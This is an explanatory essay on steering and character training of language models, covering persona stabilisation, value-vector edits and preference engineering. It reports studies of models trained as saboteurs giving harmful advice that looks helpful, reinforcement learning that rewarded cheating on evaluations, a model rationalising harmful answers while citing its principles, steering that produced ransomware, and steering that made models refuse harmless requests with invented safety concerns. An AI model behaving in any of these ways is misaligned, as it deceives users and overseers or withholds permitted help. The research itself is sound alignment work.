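Steering with the hallucination vector changed refusals much more than it changed hallucination. The side effect was welcome here. It may largely have undone damage from the training data, since models trained on the hallucination data complied with far more harmful requests than those trained on the sycophancy data. Steering with the sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. For Llama, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8% to 12% on one benchmark, while compliance fell on another.

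Tang and colleagues steered one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may explain why the traits were so much more persistent. Each result also comes from a single training run. Still, a vector extracted for one trait can evidently affect behavior that nobody meant to change.

### Training a character into the weights

Instead of correcting the Assistant trait by trait, developers can train it from a written description. AI companies already do this, but they haven't published all the details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released a public version with three stages:

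1. Write a *constitution*, a list of about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. Have a larger model answer prompts with the constitution in view, and train the smaller model to prefer those answers to its own.
3. Have the trained model write about its own character and hold conversations with a copy of itself, then train it on the results. The researchers used 10,000 reflections and 2,000 conversations per character.

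They trained eleven characters into each of three small models. Some, such as a poetic assistant, differed mainly in style. Others differed in values. For example, one was devoted to human flourishing, and another was a saboteur who gave harmful advice that looked helpful.

The researchers tested how deep the changes went by telling the models to stop role-playing and answer as their true selves. A classifier then predicted each model's character from its answers. Characters set by a system prompt often disappeared. Steered characters persisted well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and trained characters persisted best on average. In a second test, the original model gave the first reply and the trained model continued the conversation. The third stage of training raised the classifier's accuracy score (F1) in this test from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama and from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen.

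The classifier detects a character's manner, so a high score doesn't show that the character's values are equally robust. Maiya and colleagues also measured preferences by having models choose which of two traits to adopt in a conversation, without announcing the choice. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits correlated at 0.44 before training and at 0.87 after all three had learned the same loving character. But most of these traits also described manner, such as being pedantic or supportive.

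The researchers report little effect on general ability except in the saboteur, whose constitution asks for misleading answers. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to about 48% with both the flourishing and the loving characters, although its score on another benchmark rose by around ten points.

Researchers have since adapted this pipeline to control traits separately. They trained small sets of weight changes, called adapters, to raise or lower each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). If W is the model's original weights, two adapters combine as

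W′ = W + a·ΔW₁ + b·ΔW₂

where a and b set the strengths, and a negative number reverses the trait. Lowering neuroticism made a Gemma model less frustrated by impossible puzzles. Raising agreeableness reduced a Llama model's compliance with jailbreaks but made it refuse more harmless requests, and raising conscientiousness as well avoided most of that cost. *PERSONA* (2026) uses the same arithmetic on activations, adding and subtracting trait vectors while the model runs.

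The traits can't be adjusted fully independently. Even an adapter trained from a constitution that specified *no* change in any of the five traits made the model apologise more often when a user wrongly contradicted it. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in models trained to avoid large gambles. The constitution described an agent that takes a certain $40 over a coin flip for $100, but prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a certain $5. The models applied this preference to decisions in formats that the training had excluded, and statements of identity ("I am risk-averse") worked better than procedures to follow. But all four models also became more inclined to favour immediate rewards, which the constitution hadn't specified.

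### What if the Assistant itself has changed?

The most serious objection to holding the Assistant in place is that it keeps the model's values good only if the Assistant's values are good to begin with. The cap enforces a minimum position, τ, on one axis. If further training teaches the Assistant to deceive users politely, the model can do so while staying well above τ.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a model on a constitution that included avoiding harm and not cheating on evaluations, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded violations. The character training slowed one of the two resulting changes in behavior but prevented neither. Reminding the model of its constitution didn't restore its refusals. In its written reasoning before a harmful answer, the model usually claimed that the rules didn't apply to the request, so it still referred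 to its principles while acting against them.

A partial reply is that harmful training may also weaken the Assistant persona, and a cap based on the original model could then help. Vetter and colleagues saw this weakening in emergent misalignment, but Weckauff and colleagues' insecure-code models kept the Assistant's self-image even though their behaviour had changed. Lu and colleagues accept the general point, distinguishing between constructing a good persona and stabilising it, and recommend work on both. Monitoring and preventative steering can help with construction because they act while the Assistant's character is still changing.

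Protecting the Assistant's values in this way requires knowing when training sets them. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracked four Llama and Qwen models through post-training, using 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. At each checkpoint, a judge model classified the answers as supporting, opposing or neutral.

Most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, where models learn to imitate example answers, and much of it came early. The examples largely determined which view on immigration the Assistant expressed, although they weren't chosen to teach one. A small Llama model trained on real chatbot conversations became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer on immigration, and its neutrality was close to its peak after 9% of the training. When the researchers trained the same base model on a synthetic set of instructions, neutrality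 hardly changed and support rose by 15 points.

Preference optimisation usually changed these views less, because the better and worse answers in standard datasets tend to express similar values. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that differed clearly in values, preference optimisation could reshape the model's views. This may explain why the preference stage matters more in some models. In OLMo-3-7B, supervised training made the model more cautious, and preference optimisation then made it less cautious. The final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check, had little effect on its values.

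Even training aimed at one value can change others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained separate versions of four base models on 49 values taken from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and tested each version in dilemmas involving 66 values. They measured the effect on another value as

G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rises, or (a′ − a)/a if it falls

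where a and a′ are the scores for acting on that value before and after training. If training on kindness raised honesty from 0.6 to 0.8, G would be 0.5, because it closed half the remaining gap. If honesty fell to 0.3, G would be −0.5.

The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted these effects (rank correlation 0.05). The similarity between their activation vectors, extracted from responses that upheld or violated each value, predicted them much better (0.45). Most of the variation remains unexplained, but developers have a reason to compare value vectors before training, because two values that look unrelated in a constitution may change together in the model.

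## What would editing a value concept change, and for which character?

Keeping the model in the Assistant character preserves the Assistant's values, good or bad. A developer who doubted those values could try to change them directly, by finding the model's concept of what is good and making the model act on it. But if that concept changes with the character, an edit that makes the Assistant more honest might have no effect on a villain the model plays, or might make him worse.

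### Retargeting a search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposed finding a model's concept of the intended target and making it the goal of the model's internal search. A route planner works like this, since the same program finds a route to any address the user enters.

The plan assumes that the concept exists, that it keeps its meaning and that something in the model can take it as a goal. Wentworth notes that the target may lose its meaning if the AI badly handles changes in its picture of the world. A change of character could cause the same problem much sooner, because a single prompt can change the character.

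Wentworth also expects finding the concept to be harder than picking one from a list. Developers would probably have to write their target in the model's own internal vocabulary, and repeat the edit during training while the search was still forming. He guesses that "what the user intends" is easier to express this way than "human values". If the plan worked, it would solve inner alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goal its developers chose. He still wouldn't trust it on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

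Most of the discussion under the post concerns whether models contain a search process that could be given a new goal. One commenter argued that search takes a lot of computation, so trained models will rely on heuristics that suggest promising plans. If a model considers only ten plans, most of the work is coming up with them, and changing how it chooses among them achieves little. Another commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, whose heuristics for judging which moves win would be useless if its goal were to collect as many pawns as possible.

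Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment and work for any goal within it. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide whatever the destination. People also take on almost arbitrary tasks, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. A search may involve solving smaller problems along the way, so developers would change only the "outermost call", the overall goal that the smaller problems serve. The first commenter accepted that a trained system could work like this but still expected real ones to be more specialised.

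*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found signs of search in a small agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers decoded the agent's plan from its activations, square by square, and saw it apparently trying out variations. But Sokoban has only one goal, so the result doesn't show whether the agent's search would work for another. The evidence for language models is weaker. Gemma's choices respond to the preference vector but hardly change when researchers delete it, so a model's decisions may have no single input that developers could rewire.

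### Rewriting preferences by training

Developers can also change a model's preferences without locating a concept or a search. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this by training a model to give different answers to questions about what it prefers. They also introduced the method of fitting utilities to a model's choices, which they applied to outcomes such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10% fall in global poverty. Gilg and colleagues later used the same method.

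For the new preferences, they simulated a citizens' assembly. Llama-3.3-70B played six citizens for each question, with ages, jobs and incomes taken from US census data, and each citizen voted for one of two outcomes. The researchers then fine-tuned the smaller Llama-3.1-8B to match the votes by minimising

−p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B) + Σ ‖h_new − h_old‖²

Here p is the share of citizens who preferred outcome A, and P(A) and P(B) are the model's probabilities of answering "A" and "B". If four of the six chose A, the first two terms together are smallest when the model answers "A" two thirds of the time. The last term applies to ordinary text from a separate dataset and penalises changes to the activations at every layer, which helps preserve the model's other abilities.

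After training on 10,196 questions, the model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6% of 2,550 new ones, up from 73.2%. Its political preferences also became visibly less one-sided. But all the questions came from a pool of 373 outcomes, so each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average. The test therefore mainly shows that the model had learned the assembly's ranking of familiar outcomes.

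The researchers also checked whether the model acts on its utilities when it answers open-ended questions, such as which painting it would save from a museum fire. It named its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards. The connection between its preferences and its open-ended answers mostly remained, but it was weak to begin with. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, the figure was above 60%, so editing those models' preferences might change their behavior more.

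The experiment changed the default character's preferences but didn't test whether the change carried over to other characters. The change could easily have been limited to the default character. When Llama-3.3-70B was told to play American politicians, the utilities it expressed as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13, so one instruction can replace most of a model's ranking. The assembly was itself a set of prompted characters, so the target for the Assistant's values came from another model's role-play.

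### Pushing a value up inside the model

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, edited activations instead of weights. They first had to separate each value from its usual subject matter. When they asked GPT-4o for texts that did or didn't express security, the ones that did were full of words like "digital" and "financial". So they had GPT-4o rewrite each of those texts to make the character act on the opposite value, keeping the setting and sentence structure the same. A hundred such pairs were enough to train a probe for each of Schwartz's ten values.

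While the model runs, the method finds the smallest push that makes the probe confident enough that the value is present. If the probe gives probability σ(w·e + b) to activation e, where σ turns a score into a probability, and the required probability is P₀, the push along v = w/‖w‖ is

ε = [σ⁻¹(P₀) − w·e − b] / ‖w‖

when the probability is too low, and zero otherwise. In the wallet example, w = (1, −1, 0), b = 0, and "Keep the wallet" has the activation (1, 3, 4) and a score of −2. Requiring a probability of 88% means requiring a score of +2. The formula gives ε ≈ 2.83, which moves the activation to (3, 1, 4).

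This is the same operation as activation capping, but it acts along a value direction instead of the Assistant Axis and uses a threshold of τ = [σ⁻¹(P₀) − b] / ‖w‖. Jin's method also has a gate, a separate classifier that turns the edit off when the user's text doesn't involve a value.

The gate was essential. On four subjects from the MMLU knowledge test, Llama-2-7B scored 47.6% without the edit and 27.2% with the edit always on, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing. With the gate, it scored 45.5%.

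Three people judged whether the model's answers put the chosen value first. They said yes for 79% to 87% of the answers produced with the edit, compared with 47% to 52% with ordinary steering and 30% to 43% when the model was asked to play someone who held the value. The answers produced with the edit were also almost always fluent.

Jin and colleagues then told the model to play someone who *violates* the value, and the edit worked about as well as it had without that instruction. This is the closest any of these studies comes to editing a villain's values. But the judge, GPT-4o, recorded only which value the answer favoured, so we can't tell whether the villain came to value security or the edit made the model drop the villain and answer as a more conventional character. A score for how well the model stayed in character would have helped to distinguish the two.

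The vectors also separate values less cleanly than expected from the matched texts. Security and self-direction conflict in Schwartz's theory, yet their vectors point in similar directions, perhaps because both reflect whether a text is about anyone's values. Raising one may therefore partly raise the other.

### Steering a value against a user

Liscio and colleagues avoided that overlap by steering along the difference between two conflicting values. They also tested whether an edit lasts through a conversation in which the user argues for the opposite value. In total, they ran 570 combinations of model, scenario, instruction and steering method, five times each.

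They compared four methods. The first is a system prompt that favours one value. The second adds a reminder whenever a judge model notices that the assistant has strayed from it. The third adds the difference vector, a, to every activation, and the fourth weakens the push when the activation h already points the right way, using

α′ = α·σ(−h·a)

where α is the full strength. To measure the result, Liscio and colleagues ran each finished conversation through the model again without steering and applied their value probe. The vector therefore couldn't raise the score except by changing what the assistant wrote.

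The table shows the results of steering the assistant towards security while the user argued for self-direction, which all three models favoured by default. Drift is the change in the score from the first turn to the tenth, and positive numbers mean a move back towards self-direction. A judge model rated coherence from 0 to 100.

| Model | System prompt: drift / coherence | Steering vector: drift / coherence | Coherence with no steering |
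|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +0.15 / 80.4 | +0.21 / 21.5 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.56 / 92.8 | −0.28 / 28.4 | 92.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +1.35 / 92.9 | +0.50 / 77.8 | 93.1 |

The prompted Llama models kept writing fluently, but their answers moved back towards self-direction. The vector reduced or reversed that movement but made the two smaller models repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Repetitive text tends to get a similar score at every turn, so the repetition may partly explain the vector's apparent stability. The adaptive methods didn't solve either problem. The softer vector still left Qwen's coherence at 35.2.

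Steering the other way, towards self-direction, left the text fluent in all three models, so a developer who tested only that direction would have missed the failure. Pushing against a model's preferences doesn't fully explain the failure, because on the other pair of values, steering the Llamas towards universalism, which they already favoured, made their text break down.

When the assistant and the user disagree, the value the model already favours usually wins. So an edit can probably strengthen that value much more easily than it can install the opposite one.

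### One edit and three characters

Mazeika and colleagues trained a model's answers, Jin and colleagues pushed its activations towards text that upholds a value, and Liscio and colleagues used prompts and a steering vector. In all three studies, the model went on choosing its words as before, with different weights or a different input, so none of them retargeted a search. Following one such edit helps show what it would do to other characters.

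Suppose a developer tries to make a model more honest by raising the score of honest acts. The developer uses the direction found on the Assistant and adds 3 × (1, −1, 0) to the activation whenever the text describes an honest act. This raises the score of returning the wallet by 6 and does not change the score of keeping it. For the Assistant, the score of returning the wallet goes from +2 to +8 under all three hypotheses. The Assistant would have returned the wallet anyway, so a test on the Assistant would look like a success, but the developer would learn nothing from it about the other characters.

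| Hypothesis | Prompted villain's scores for return / keep after the edit | What the villain does |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | +8 / −2 | Keeps the wallet, more firmly than before |
| Character-relative | +4 / +2 | Returns the wallet |
| Separate | +6 / 0 on the Assistant's probe, unchanged on his own | Keeps the wallet, as before |

If the value concept stays the same across characters, the edit makes this villain less honest. He picks whatever the model represents as bad, and the edit makes the model represent honesty as even better. The edit would not make an amoralist less honest, because his choices don't depend on how good the model rates each option.

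If the concept is character-relative, the edit works only if it is large enough. The villain starts with −2 for returning the wallet and +2 for keeping it, so he would still keep it if the edit raised the value of returning it by only 2 or 3 points. A developer who had tuned the edit's strength on the Assistant would probably have set it too low, because the Assistant returns the wallet even without the edit.

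The results for Gemma's evil persona fit the middle row, since it chose benign tasks when researchers raised those tasks' scores. But the researchers were steering its choices from outside, and it might have gone back to preferring harm as soon as they stopped. A more demanding test would use honest acts that the edit doesn't cover. If an edit raises a villain's score for returning wallets and he also starts repaying his debts, it has changed more than his response to sentences about returning wallets.

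For a *fine-tuned* villain, the result also depends on whether the developer makes the edit before or after the fine-tuning. If the developer edits activations afterward, the edit relies on a direction that the fine-tuning may have made obsolete. That may have happened with Qwen's sadist, in which case the edit would do nothing, as in the bottom row. An Assistant probe partly worked on the malicious version of Llama, which gives more reason for hope. If the developer instead trains the edit into the weights, as Mazeika and colleagues did, and the villain's training comes later, that training may overwrite the edit.

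### Changing a preference or strengthening it

Suppose the developer follows Wentworth's plan more literally and makes the model pursue whatever its value concept scores highly. If that concept depends on the character, this would be a mistake, because the villain's concept already scores keeping the wallet highly and the plan would make him a more effective villain.

Under the rule that Gilg and colleagues used to turn scores into choices, if the villain scores keeping the wallet 0.5 higher than returning it, he keeps it 69% of the time. Doubling every score strengthens this preference, widening the gap to 1 and raising the figure to 84%. Adding 1 to the original score for returning the wallet makes him prefer to return it, and he then keeps it 31% of the time.

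Gemma shows both effects, depending on where researchers add the preference vector. Adding it to the tokens of one task makes the current character favour that task. Adding it to every token of an open-ended conversation tends to amplify the character, and the evil persona gave more evil answers. Raising all scores equally should change nothing under the rule above, but the model can also refuse in a conversation, and a general rise seems to make refusing less attractive.

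A developer who mistook this vector for a concept of the good and turned it up everywhere would make the model much more dangerous. When Gilg and colleagues steered the ordinary Assistant in this way at a strength of 5%, it fulfilled 65% of harmful requests, up from 0%, and its answers included working ransomware. At 3%, the Assistant fulfilled 45% and the evil persona 95%. They attribute the evil persona's compliance to the change of character, but the vector also seems to weaken refusal by itself, since the ordinary Assistant fulfilled so many of the requests. Steering the other way made the Assistant refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns to justify refusing.

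Editing only the relevant words avoids some of this, but the choice between raising and lowering their score still needs care. In one long prompt, a finance chief asks for help with an email tipping off a friend about a secret acquisition. Raising the score of the words about the tip stopped Gemma from flagging the problem. In versions with no ethical problem, lowering the score of the corresponding words made it raise a false alarm 49% of the time, compared with 2% when the researchers steered a neutral passage instead. An edit meant to discourage dishonesty could therefore also lead the model to accuse people who have done nothing wrong.

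### Editing the concept or holding the character

The two interventions fail under different conditions, and so a developer would have to watch for different signs.

| | Editing a value concept | Stabilising the Assistant persona |
|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | The direction means the same thing for the active character, and choices depend on it | The Assistant has good values, and moving away from it makes harm more likely |
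| What it changes | How the model scores certain acts | Which character is speaking |
| When it fails | The direction changes meaning or sign, or other signals decide the choice | The Assistant itself has changed, or a harmful character is close to it |
| How failure would show | Unchanged or reversed choices in fluent text, or broken text if the push is too strong | Harmful answers in the Assistant's usual voice, or role-play that no longer convinces |
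| What it does if the character changes | Helps, does nothing or backfires, depending on how the characters represent value | Moves the model back towards the Assistant |

The strongest argument for editing the concept is that the Assistant's own values may be wrong, and a cap can't correct them. An edit could also leave a character's voice unchanged, so a novelist's extremist would still talk like one but wouldn't give the reader a working recipe for a bomb. And because the edit targets a specific value, developers can check whether that value has changed.

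Stabilising the persona doesn't require anyone to understand how the model represents value. Even if every character has a separate concept of value, a developer can keep the model close to the one character whose values people have tested. The method also seems fairly tolerant of errors in the steering direction. Lu and colleagues got similar results on jailbreaks when they steered along the first principal component of their characters instead of the Assistant Axis. They also measured the method's effect on harmful answers, so it has more evidence behind it than value edits, where the evidence is mostly about which value an answer expresses.

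The two approaches can affect the same behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares them on sycophancy in versions of Gemma and Qwen. One vector was built from the difference between sycophantic and honest answers. The others were ready-made role vectors, each pointing from the default Assistant towards a role, and some reduced sycophancy about as well as the purpose-built vector. These role vectors moved the model away from the default Assistant, which was too sycophantic, so a cap on the Assistant Axis could have blocked the improvement.

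### Combining them

A developer could use both the cap and the value edit. The cap would keep the model near characters on which the edit is known to work, and the edit would correct faults in the Assistant that the cap would preserve. Both methods set a minimum along a direction, so they are easy to run together, but they can interfere. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of ρ, moving the activation by ε along one also moves it by ρε along the other. With ρ = −0.5, raising the activation by 2 units along the value direction moves it 1 unit away from the Assistant. If the cap then restores that unit, it lowers the activation along the value direction by 0.5. The developer could measure the angle beforehand to see whether the two pushes have to be calculated together.

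The cap has to be loose wherever users want role-play, so the edit must work there for characters other than the Assistant. Fitting the edit on several characters should help, as it did for the preference probe, but the meaning of the direction depends on the labels used to fit it. If the labels come from each character's own choices, a high score means "good according to whoever is speaking". If acts are instead labeled by whether they are honest, regardless of who is speaking, the direction may represent honesty for both a saint and a swindler without influencing how either behaves.

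An edit that raises the score of honest acts for every character needs both directions. The fixed labels identify the honest acts, much as Jin's gate identifies questions about values, and the character-relative direction makes the current character want to perform them. Jin's matched texts could serve as training data if each pair were written in the voices of many characters, so that neither probe could rely on how one character talks.

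This design would still depend on the characters using the same direction when they make choices. The developer could check this by leaving some characters out of the fitting, including one trained into the weights, and then testing the edit on them over whole conversations. A saboteur who gives bad advice in a helpful tone would be an especially useful test, because he may be close enough to the Assistant that a cap would barely affect him.
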